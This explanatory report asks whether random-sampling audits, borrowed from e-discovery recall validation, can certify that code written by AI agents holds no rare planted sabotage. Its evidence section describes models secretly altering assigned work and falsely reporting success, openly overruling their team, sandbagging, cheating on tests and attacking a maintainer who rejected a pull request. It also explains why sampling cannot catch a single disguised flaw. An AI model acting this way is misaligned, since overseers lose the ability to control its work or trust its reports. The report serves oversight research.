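# Can random sampling certify that code written by AI agents is free of rare deliberate sabotage?

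## What would be certified, and what counts as sabotage?

Random sampling is a way of checking a collection too large for anyone to read in full. A reviewer examines some items drawn at random and uses probability theory to put a limit on how many bad items the rest can hold. Lawyers do this after software has sorted millions of documents for a lawsuit, to show that the software missed little. Software companies now have a similar problem, because AI agents write much of their code, faster than people can read it. The lawyers' method is fairly easy to adapt. An automated tool picks out the suspicious code, and a reviewer samples the rest and issues a statement about how much the tool can have missed.

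How useful such a statement is depends on the kind of flaw one is looking for. Mistakes tend to be numerous, but there may be only one deliberate flaw in the whole code base, and its writer had every reason to make it look like the code around it.

### How much code agents write, and how much of it people read

A coding agent is a language model that can open and edit files, run programs and react to the results, so it can complete a task with little help. It usually delivers its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person or an automatic rule then merges into the shared code base. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its own use of AI for coding has changed. Until 2025 its staff copied short snippets from a chat window. Then agents began to edit whole files, and now they run code themselves and hand hours of work to other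 agents. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

The share has risen since. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%. Anthropic also said in the filing that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. It had given a figure of eight times for the second quarter, though the two measures may not be comparable. The company does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not state how much of the generated code reaches production without people editing it. The 90% figure is therefore poor evidence of how much unread code is running,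 although it is good evidence that agents do most of the writing.

*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the company's new constraint. Anthropic therefore has another instance of Claude read proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on its past code changes, it found that the tool would have stopped about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents on its chat site, claude.ai.

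Outside the companies, the best record is GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted an agent's mark on 22% of public pull requests there in July 2026. This is a minimum, since many agents leave no mark.

Most agent-written pull requests in popular projects have no recorded human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests in projects starred by at least 100 users. They found no recorded review for 20,621 (61%), and other agents were the only reviewers of a further 7,625. The remaining 5,350 (15.9%) had some visible human involvement.

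Duma and colleagues can count only recorded review, so a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without comment counts as not having reviewed it. But they define human involvement broadly. A bare "looks good to me" qualifies, and more than a quarter of the human comments were commands to an agent. Their most useful comparison is within projects that received pull requests from both agents and people. Humans took a visible part in 30.1% of those from agents and 30.8% of those from people, so light review seems to be normal in open source whoever wrote the code.

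Newer counts differ on how many merged agent pull requests get no human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is also the usual level for human-written pull requests. Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5% of those merged in July and August 2026. Its sample is small (268 pull requests), but part of the gap is probably due to Amplifying counting only a human other than the author as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, against 21.5% for human-written ones. They warn that the comparison with human code reverses depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

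On a cautious reading, a large minority of agent-written changes, and possibly most, enter public projects without visible review by an independent person. The public record doesn't show how often this happens in private code bases, which hold much of the commercially important code.

### Ordinary defects and planted flaws

An ordinary defect is an unintended mistake in code. A planted flaw is a defect that the writer introduced on purpose and meant to go unnoticed. Sabotage here means planting such a flaw, whether the writer is a model acting on its own, a model following instructions, or a person. The two kinds of defect can look identical in the code. A missing check, for example, could be either one. A planted flaw differs from an ordinary defect because the writer intends it, chooses to make it rare, and disguises it.

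Intent is the defining property and the hardest to establish. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether the model in each incident had made an ordinary mistake or had knowingly acted against its operator. They looked at what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs. They treated the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the model. An auditor who has only a finished function has almost none of this evidence. However, certifying the number of flaws does not require establishing motive. Intent matters to the statistics because it produces the other two properties.

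A coding process that produces a defect once tends to produce similar ones again, so ordinary defects have something like a rate, which a sample measures well. A saboteur, however, chooses how many flaws to plant. If one is enough, a second only adds to the risk of discovery, so an auditor cannot count on there being other planted flaws that would reveal the first.

Disguise makes a flaw harder to recognize when a reviewer looks at it. An ordinary defect may be very hard to see by accident, but a saboteur chooses a flaw with a reviewer in mind. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) includes a code game that requires such disguise. One model tries to get bugs past another, and it wins only if several consequential bugs stay in the code base for a simulated two weeks without looking suspicious enough to prompt a closer inspection.

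An action can have some of these properties without the others. In one common case, an agent halts a job against orders and then tells the team. It has acted with intent, but it has hidden nothing and planted no flaw in the sense used here.

### The evidence that models sabotage code

Most of the early evidence comes from models that researchers had told or trained to misbehave. In the 2024 game, the attacking model won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus as reviewer and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Anthropic had tilted the rules in the attacker's favour. In a related test, Anthropic trained a model to underperform deliberately on questions about dangerous capabilities. The model's score fell to 36.1% of its normal level, and further safety training brought it back to 95.6%. All of these models are more than two years old, and attackers and reviewers have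 both improved a great deal since. These experiments also measure only ability, so they don't show whether a model would sabotage code without being told or trained to.

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI laboratory, each as the main research agent on a project to remove certain internal representations from another model. According to the project's message history, the agent had already objected to the latest step, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted its right to post. Nobody told the agent to interfere. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. One of the twelve, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, classified all the outcomes, including its own.

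Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. In the run the researchers describe at length, it altered the job to finish normally without making the change the team had ordered, then reported success. It disclosed the alteration only when the project lead asked directly whether the summary had left anything out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, making a backup that it did not mention, which is hardly a flaw. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs, but many of them openly overruled the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

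These numbers are a poor basis for a forecast because the researchers were looking for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model's clean score may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would lead it to act covertly. The researchers note that twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rank models. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. The experiment does establish that at least one frontier model, without being told to, will secretly change the work it was given and report it as done. How often this would happen in ordinary work, where few agents have a history of overruled objections, is unknown.

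Agents have also misbehaved outside simulations in ways that resemble sabotage but don't involve a planted flaw. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, to make him reverse his decision to reject its pull request. The attack was hostile and deliberate, but it was public and did not change the code. The cheating reported in Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is closer to a planted flaw. A monitoring model checked about 1,600 transcripts from agents doing alignment research and found attempts at cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic already knew that its agents could cheat by taking the answers to a test from a remote server or by picking out favourable results. Such cheating is meant to improve a score immediately, whereas a planted flaw stays in the code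 to take effect later. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to show in its written reasoning, but adds that this may not hold for future models.

Known cases are a poor guide to the total number of planted flaws, because nobody has so far documented the ones that did what their writers wanted.

### The running example and its vocabulary

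Suppose agents have written a code base of 100,000 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and an auditor wants to certify it. Some functions may be flawed, and the auditor does not know whether the number is one, ten or a thousand. For simplicity, we assume each flaw sits inside a single function.

The function is the *item* here: the unit that the auditor samples and judges. It could as well be a pull request, or in a lawsuit a document. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are flawed, so the three cases correspond to a prevalence of 0.001%, 0.01% and 1%. Before the audit a *detector* sorts the items. It may be a scanner, a classifier or an AI reviewer, and it divides the code base into a *flagged pool*, which people then review, and an *unflagged pool*, which they do not. With a thousand flawed functions the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

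| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pool | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Unflagged pool | 200 | 94,800 | 95,000 |
| Whole code base | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of all flawed items that the detector found, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The *elusion rate* is the share of unflagged items that are flawed, here 200 of 95,000, or about 0.2%. A low elusion rate does not show that a detector is good when flawed functions are scarce. In this code base, a detector that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 1%, with a recall of zero.

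An auditor would not know every number in the table. The pool sizes are known, and a review of the flagged pool should find the 800, but the 200 is unknown. The random sample from the unflagged pool is meant to put an upper limit on it. The auditor draws this sample from a *sampling frame*, a list of items, and anything not on the list cannot be selected. This matters in practice because in some of the Gemini runs the model tampered with configuration or data, which a list of functions would not include.

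A reviewer then examines each sampled item. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the reviewer recognises the flaw in a flawed item, and it may be well below one if the flaw is disguised. A *clean sample* is one in which the reviewer finds no flaws, though it may still contain flaws the reviewer missed.

The auditor uses the sample to compute a *certificate*, which states, at a given confidence level, a bound on the number of misses, the rate of misses or the recall. The *confidence level* describes the procedure. At 95%, if the auditor repeatedly drew fresh random samples from the same pool and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would be true in the long run. People often misread this as a 95% probability that this particular code is clean.

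If the code base holds one flawed function instead of a thousand, recall is either 100% or zero, depending on whether the detector catches it. If the detector misses it, the elusion rate is one in 95,000. A certificate that at most 0.1% of the unflagged functions are flawed would be a respectable result for ordinary defects, but it would allow up to 95 flawed functions.

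## How does e-discovery certify that a search missed little?

In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on the matters in dispute. Lawyers call this discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are emails, chats and other electronic files. The party that holds the documents also searches them, so the other side must either trust that the search was thorough or ask for evidence.

A searcher's own impression is poor evidence of how much a search has missed. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus et al., 2024) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced searchers ran keyword queries until they thought they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only 20%. Reading every document is hardly practical in a large case. At 300 documents a day, one reviewer would need about nine years without a day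 off to read a million.

### From collection to validation

*Technology-assisted review* is a search in which software learns from lawyers' decisions and applies what it learns to documents that no lawyer has read. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes the steps in detail, and they are broadly the same in every version. The party first collects files from the people likely to hold relevant material. This fixes the sampling frame, so no later sample can include documents from a phone that nobody searched. Lawyers then read some of the documents and mark each one as relevant or not. The software uses these examples to build a classifier, which scores the remaining documents by how closely their language resembles that of the relevant ones. Reviewers read the documents with high scores. After they stop, the party uses a random sample to estimate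 how much they missed.

The versions differ mainly in when the training happens. In a two-phase review, lawyers train the classifier until its predictions agree well enough with their decisions on a separate control set. They then stop training it, use it to score the whole collection, and review everything above a cut-off. In a one-phase review, training continues throughout. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents, their decisions update the classifier, and they move on to the documents that now rank highest. The flagged pool is everything they have read by the time they stop.

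Reviewers usually stop when relevant documents become scarce. O'Halloran and colleagues, for example, ended a review when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. This shows that few relevant documents remain among those the classifier scored highly, but it doesn't rule out that the classifier gave low scores to a whole type of relevant document.

### Three ways to estimate recall

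An auditor has to sample documents that the search did not flag, because the flagged ones cannot show how much it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing any collection with a second one that is identical except that every unflagged document is relevant. An auditor who reads only flagged documents sees the same thing in both collections, and so must report the same upper limit on the misses. To be true of the second collection, that limit has to cover the entire unflagged pool, which makes it useless.

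An *elusion test* does only that. The auditor draws a random sample from the unflagged pool, and the share of relevant documents in it is an estimate of the elusion rate. Multiplying this by the size of the pool gives the number missed, and then

recall = relevant found / (relevant found + relevant missed)

The recall that a sample can certify depends heavily on how many relevant documents there were to find. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers sample 383 documents from an unread pool of 100,000 and find 5 relevant ones. At 95% confidence, the pool then holds between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. If the reviewers have already found 30,000, recall (the share of all relevant documents that they found) is between 91% and 99%. If they have found only 4,000, it is between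 57% and 91%.

An elusion test takes the number found straight from the reviewers' decisions. To check that number as well, the auditor can sample both pools. In a one-phase review the flagged pool contains documents that reviewers marked relevant and others that they read and rejected, so the auditor samples each group. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the difference with an invented collection of five million documents:

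| | Marked relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in total | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. The full sample gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Most of the gap comes from an estimated 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected, which the elusion test leaves out because it samples only unread documents. A 40% error rate among rejected documents is extreme, but lower error rates also make the elusion test overstate recall.

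An independent reviewer can also estimate recall directly, using a random sample of relevant documents. The reviewer reads documents drawn at random from the whole collection until enough relevant ones turn up, then checks how many of those the search had found. If it had found 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%. The sample has to come from the whole collection, because relevant documents taken from the search's own results would all count as found. The rarer relevant documents are, the more the reviewer has to read. In one test category used in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021), about one document in 410 was relevant, so finding 50 would mean reading some 20,000.

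### A worked example

So far these are mostly estimates. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out a full certificate for a sample from both pools. In their example, the search flagged 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and left 70,000. They want 95% confidence that two limits both hold, one on what the search missed and one on what it found. They allow each limit a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%.

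The auditor draws 300 of the 70,000 unflagged sentences and finds none relevant. The best single guess is that the search missed nothing, but a sample of this size could easily contain none of several hundred missed sentences. To find an upper limit on the misses, suppose the pool holds M relevant sentences. The first draw is irrelevant with probability (70,000 − M)/70,000. The auditor does not put sentences back, so if the first was irrelevant, the second is too with probability (69,999 − M)/69,999, and so on. Multiplying all 300 fractions gives the probability of a clean sample. (Counts drawn without replacement follow the hypergeometric distribution.) This probability falls as M rises. The certificate's upper limit is the largest M that keeps it at or above 2.5%, which is 853.

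The auditor also draws 500 of the 30,000 flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant. That suggests about 6,000 in the pool, but a lucky draw could produce 100 from a smaller number. The same reasoning in the other direction asks how few relevant sentences the pool could hold before a count of 100 or more becomes too improbable. The answer is 4,983. Putting the two limits together,

recall ≥ 4,983 / (4,983 + 853) = 0.8538

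This lower limit rounds to 85.4%, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report "at least 85.3%" because rounding up would overstate it.

A single sentence can change the result considerably. If one of the 300 unflagged sentences had been relevant, the limit on misses would have risen to 1,287 and the certified recall would have fallen to 79%. If two had been relevant, the limit would have been 1,668 and the certified recall just under 75%.

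A clean sample also certifies a lower recall when flaws are rarer. In the code base of 100,000 functions described earlier, suppose people review all 5,000 flagged functions and find 800 flawed ones. An auditor then draws 300 of the 95,000 unflagged functions and finds no flaws. At 95% confidence, the unflagged functions could still include up to about 940 flawed ones, so the certified recall would be about 46%.

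All of these limits assume that the reviewer judges every sampled item correctly and that the search was final before anyone looked at the sample. Reviewers often violate the second assumption by using samples to decide when to stop searching.

### When to stop, and why repeated checks mislead

In one-phase reviews, reviewers commonly read until relevant documents become scarce, then draw a random sample from the unread documents. If the sample is clean, the review ends. If not, they add the sample to the classifier's training data, continue reviewing for a while and test again.

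Lewis and colleagues explain that this spoils the guarantee because a poor search can still produce a good sample by luck, and anyone who stops at the first good result will stop too often on a lucky one. Suppose a search is so poor that a clean sample would come up only 5% of the time. If the reviewers test it on five fresh samples and barely improve it in between, the chance of at least one clean sample is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

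Reviewers who track their progress on a fixed set of known relevant documents have the same problem. Lewis and colleagues show this with a large collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. Reviewers who track a random set of ten documents and stop on reaching the fifth will on average have covered only about 45% of the collection.

They solve this by estimating the stopping point itself. If the review ran to the end, each document would have a position in the order in which the reviewers reached them, and one relevant document would bring recall to 80%. Its position is a *quantile*, the point below which a given share of values lies, and statisticians have long known how to bound one from a random sample.

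The procedure starts with a random set of r relevant documents, which an independent reviewer identifies. The main reviewers stop when they have found j of them, where j is fixed in advance. Each document in the set has about an 80% chance of lying within the first 80% of relevant documents, so the number that do, X, behaves like the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The rule picks the smallest j for which P(X < j) is at least 95%. The j-th document then almost always lies at or beyond the 80% point, and the reviewers have met the target by the time they reach it. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, the stopping points include:

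| Relevant documents in the random set | Stop after finding | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Every row requires finding more than 80% of the set, which is where a naive check would stop. The extra margin is needed for certainty, and it shrinks as the set grows. With 13 documents or fewer, even finding all of them would not be enough. Small sets can also increase the total work, because reviewers have to go far past the target to find the last few documents. In one of the researchers' test categories, the most demanding of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much effort with a set of 14 as with a set of 30.

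Lewis and colleagues also offer a simpler rule that gives a point estimate of recall without a confidence level. It requires at most one more document from the set than the naive check does. Under an older rule by Cormack and Grossman, reviewers continue until they have found all ten documents in a random sample of relevant ones. This rule is a special case of the method with a confidence level, and it certifies recall of just over 74%, slightly more than the 70% Cormack and Grossman had claimed. But a single wrong label among the ten could keep the review running for a very long time.

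Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's 2020 rule, which they designed for screening research papers, samples the unread pool instead. Suppose reviewers have found 4,000 relevant documents and want 80% recall. They have fallen short if more than 1,000 relevant documents remain unread. They draw unread documents at random and use the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the probability of finding so few relevant ones if the pool holds 1,001. They stop if that probability is below 5%. In a pool of 100,000, about 300 draws with no relevant documents would be enough.

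Lewis and colleagues object that such rules change how reviewers select documents, which most commercial software does not allow. The 5% also applies only to a single test with a sample size fixed in advance, so repeating the test after every few documents brings the bias back.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow reviewers who fail a test to use the sample to improve the search. The reviewers must then draw a fresh sample for the next certificate, unless they planned from the start to correct for repeated testing.

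### The 2024 comparison

O'Halloran and colleagues compared an elusion test with a broader sample in an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company's accounts, with about $1 billion at stake. They took 169,000 documents from a collection of over 300 million and combined the other side's requests into ten. Ten barristers, working in pairs, reviewed the documents for each request with both Grossman and Cormack's own one-phase tool and a leading commercial product.

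For the commercial product, the researchers estimated recall in two ways. The barristers who had done the review judged an elusion sample. Separately, an independent reviewer who did not know the earlier decisions judged a *stratified* sample, which takes a set number of documents from each of several groups. It had 400 documents from each of ten groups, defined mainly by which tool had found a document and how the barristers had marked it, and 1,600 that neither tool had found. An independent reviewer also judged the elusion sample again. The lawsuit settled before the work was complete, which left six requests with every estimate:

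| Request | Stratified sample | Elusion sample, original reviewers | Same elusion sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion test gave a higher estimate than the stratified sample for five of the six requests, by 16 to 36 percentage points. For request 4, its estimate was 14 points lower. Using an independent reviewer did not reliably help. The elusion estimate for request 7 moved further from the stratified one, and the estimate for request 9 fell from 91% to 40%. Elusion samples usually contain few relevant documents, so a few changed judgements can change the estimate a lot.

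O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers should stop using the elusion test. Their six requests from one lawsuit are too few to show how large the error usually is, and two of the five researchers had built one of the competing tools. But the test takes the reviewers' decisions as correct, so it would be expected to overstate recall, and a later study found that it did. In June 2026, ACEDS reports, the law firm Redgrave measured one review both ways. The elusion sample contained nothing relevant, which implied 100% recall, while a random sample of the whole collection gave 64%. Reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

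### What courts and parties accept

American courts do not require a particular level of recall. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each discovery response. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case, the amount at stake and the importance of the issues. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to what is proportional to the case, so a party need not spend more on a search than the result is likely to be worth. In a 2014 decision quoted by Ahmadia and colleagues, a federal court expected diligence and good faith but wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process".

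People often aim for 75% or 80% recall. O'Halloran and colleagues call 75% or more "reasonably high recall", ACEDS uses 75% as the minimum in its sample-size example, and Lewis and colleagues use 80%. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, advise against a fixed target. They cite a 2024 order in the sexual assault litigation against Uber. The court made the company disclose its recall but declined to set a minimum.

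The technology itself is no longer controversial. A federal court approved its use in 2012, and Grossman and Cormack note that courts in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have too. Parties still dispute whether a particular process and its result were reasonable, and some courts have become more demanding about validation. According to ACEDS, the courts in the Uber case and in a lawsuit over insulin prices both rejected the defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample alone. They ordered samples from all three groups of documents, following a protocol that Grossman had written as a court-appointed expert in a 2018 antitrust case. In the insulin decision, from April 2025, the judge was reluctant to impose a method on the defendant but found that its proposal might produce unreliable recall figures. The ACEDS article is partisan, since its author has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers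 in both cases, but it quotes the insulin order at length.

### Reviews by large language models

Some parties now use a large language model in place of the trained classifier. In the workflow that Ahmadia and colleagues describe, lawyers write a prompt that explains what counts as relevant, and the model applies it to a control set. Human reviewers mark the same documents without seeing the model's answers. The lawyers revise the prompt until the model and the reviewers agree closely enough, and the model then classifies the whole collection.

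The mathematics of validation stays the same, because the limits in the worked example do not depend on how the detector works. But the control set cannot be used to certify the search, because the lawyers used it to shape the prompt. If nobody reads the documents that the model marked as relevant, it is also uncertain how many relevant documents the model found, so the auditor has to sample both those documents and the rest.

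The Redgrave study also tested a language model. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the firm reviewed the same 45,004 documents twice, using a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A language-model tool found 88% of the relevant documents, and a team of 24 people working with a one-phase tool found 64%. Both figures are based on one expert's blind review of 1,000 random documents, of which 73 were relevant. With so few relevant documents, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but both figures depend on one expert's idea of relevance. Relativity sells both tools, and Keeling's *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website, presents his firm's findings as an independent study.

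The law is less settled for generative AI than for older tools. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no authority declaring generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are relevant, so a party that uses it has more reason to validate the result well. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that a recall estimate is meaningful only if the people who judge the sample are independent of the review, and they propose building blind assessment into the workflow. By the same argument, the model that did the review should not also judge the sample.

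### Does recall measure the right thing?

Recall counts every relevant document equally, even though a single email can decide a lawsuit. A search with 85% recall would get the same certificate whether it missed only routine copies or the one message that proves fraud. Grossman and Cormack themselves questioned the reliance on recall in a 2014 article.

Courts can respond by also asking how important the missed documents are. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2023 order in a case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens that required the parties to estimate both how many relevant documents a review had missed and how much those documents mattered. If the missed documents in the sample are all duplicates or marginal, the search probably lost little of value. O'Halloran and colleagues add that one-phase review tends to find the most important documents first. An important fact also tends to appear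 in several documents, such as replies, attachments and minutes, so a search can miss one and still uncover the fact.

This is a reasonable answer for most lawsuits, but it relies on important documents being fairly numerous or resembling the ones the search found. A party could try to certify recall for the important documents alone, but in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, the clean sample of 300 would still allow up to 853 misses. If reviewers had read the whole flagged pool and found 50 important documents, the certified recall for those would be between 5% and 6%. If the search had missed exactly one decisive document, the sample would have had a 300 in 70,000 chance, or about 0.4%, of including it.

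## How large must a sample be to rule out a rare flaw?

The clean sample behind the 85.4% recall certificate was still consistent with up to 853 missed sentences. A larger sample would lower that number, but the size needed depends on what the auditor wants to rule out. A few hundred inspections can rule out a high rate of flaws in a code base of any size, but ruling out a handful of flaws can require inspecting most of the code.

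The calculations below assume that the reviewer recognises every flawed function in the sample. Real reviewers miss some, so real audits need larger samples.

### Ruling out a rate

If a share p of the functions in a very large pool is flawed, a function drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n functions drawn at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of functions are flawed, a sample of 100 contains no flawed functions 37% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence against a 1% rate. At the same rate, a sample of 299 contains no flawed functions slightly less than 5% of the time.

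To turn this into a certificate, the auditor reasons as in the earlier worked example and reports the highest rate at which a clean sample would still have had a probability of at least δ, the acceptable chance of a false certificate (0.05 for 95% confidence). Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ and solving for p gives the bound

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no smaller sample can support the same bound. With fewer draws, a pool with slightly more flaws than the certificate allows would produce a clean sample more than 5% of the time.

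They also give the sample sizes for an auditor who issues ten certificates and wants 95% confidence that all ten are true:

| Rate to rule out | Clean sample for one certificate | Clean sample for each of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 |

Splitting the 5% risk of error between ten certificates less than doubles the sample for each.

The middle column follows a simple pattern. The bound can also be written as 1 − e^(−x), where x = ln(1/δ)/n, and for small x this is very close to x. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or almost exactly 3. A clean sample of n items therefore rules out rates above about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications.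 A surgeon with 100 such operations can claim only that the risk is below about 3%. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

The formula doesn't include the size of the code base, so a clean sample of 299 functions rules out a 1% flaw rate whether the code base has 100,000 functions or ten million. Large code bases therefore don't need larger samples, but the number of flaws that could remain grows with the size of the code base. In the larger one, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 100,000 flawed functions.

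A sample of the minimum size can fail a pool that meets the target but has some ordinary defects. If the true flaw rate is 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% target, a sample of 299 contains at least one flaw about a quarter of the time, and the auditor then cannot certify the target. The probability that a good enough pool passes is the *power* of the test. An auditor can raise it by planning a larger sample and allowing one flaw in it. With 473 draws and at most one flaw, the auditor can still rule out a 1% rate, and a pool with a 0.1% rate passes 92% of the time.

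Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, build this into a procedure. Developers may test a classifier however they like while improving it. They then estimate how far it exceeds the target, choose a sample size that gives it a good chance of passing, and test it once on a fresh sample of that size. Certifying a classifier that barely meets the target takes a very large sample.

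If only one of 100,000 functions is flawed, a random sample of 299 will miss it in 99.7% of audits, and the code base will pass.

### Ruling out a number

One flaw in 100,000 functions is a rate of 0.001%. Under the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes 300,000 inspections, three times as many as there are functions. This result is absurd because the rule assumes an unlimited supply of functions. In a finite code base, each inspection leaves one fewer function that could contain a flaw.

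The finite version is easiest to derive by following the flaws instead of the draws. Suppose a pool of N functions contains m flawed ones, and the auditor draws n functions without putting any back. Any particular flawed function is outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it is, the n sampled functions are all among the other N − 1, so the next flawed function is outside the sample with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), which is slightly lower. The same holds for each further flaw. The chance that the sample misses all m is therefore at most (1 − n/N)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

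n ≥ N(1 − δ^(1/m))

A clean sample of this size rules out m or more flaws. For 100,000 functions at 95% confidence, with the whole code base as the pool, the sizes are:

| Flaws to rule out | Clean sample needed | Share of the code base |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 or more | 2,952 | 3% |
| 10 or more | 25,887 | 26% |
| 5 or more | 45,072 | 45% |
| 2 or more | 77,640 | 78% |
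| 1 or more | 95,000 | 95% |

(The exact hypergeometric calculation lowers these by two functions at most.)

In the upper rows, the sample is about 3N/m, which is the rule of three with m/N as the rate, so ruling out a tenth as many flaws requires a sample about ten times as large. In the lower rows, the sample grows more slowly, but only because it already covers much of the code base. A random sample contains a single flaw with a probability equal to the share of functions sampled, so 95% confidence requires inspecting 95% of the functions, and even 50% confidence requires inspecting half.

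A fairly generous audit might inspect 3,000 functions, which would take one person about 500 hours at ten minutes per function. If the code base contains 100 flaws, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. That chance falls to 26% if there are ten flaws and 3% if there is one. After a clean sample, the auditor can certify that there are at most 98 flaws. If there is exactly one, the certificate is true, but 97 audits in 100 will produce it without finding the flaw.

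Sampling larger units, such as files, doesn't reduce the work. If the 100,000 functions are in 2,000 files of 50 functions each, ruling out a single flawed file requires sampling 1,900 files, which contain 95,000 functions. If agents make the code base ten times as large, the sample needed to rule out a given number of flaws also becomes about ten times as large, but the sample needed to rule out a given rate stays the same.

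A detector reduces the sample somewhat, because the auditor has to sample only the functions it did not flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that when a detector leaves 70% of a collection unflagged, a sample of 300 items from the unflagged pool gives the same bound on misses as a sample of about 431 from the whole collection. The saving is smaller if the detector flags only 5,000 of 100,000 functions. Ruling out a single miss then takes 90,250 inspections in the unflagged pool, and people also have to review the 5,000 flagged functions. A detector that flagged 80,000 functions would cut the sample to 19,000, but reviewing the flagged functions would raise the total to 99,000.

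### Why a cleverer audit does not help much

The comparison of two collections in the previous section shows that an auditor cannot avoid this work by learning more from the flagged pool, which people review anyway.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this holds even for an auditor who knows the detector's decision on every item and has an unlimited supply of additional unjudged items. In the running example, a perfect review of all 5,000 flagged functions cannot lower the limit on misses below 95,000.

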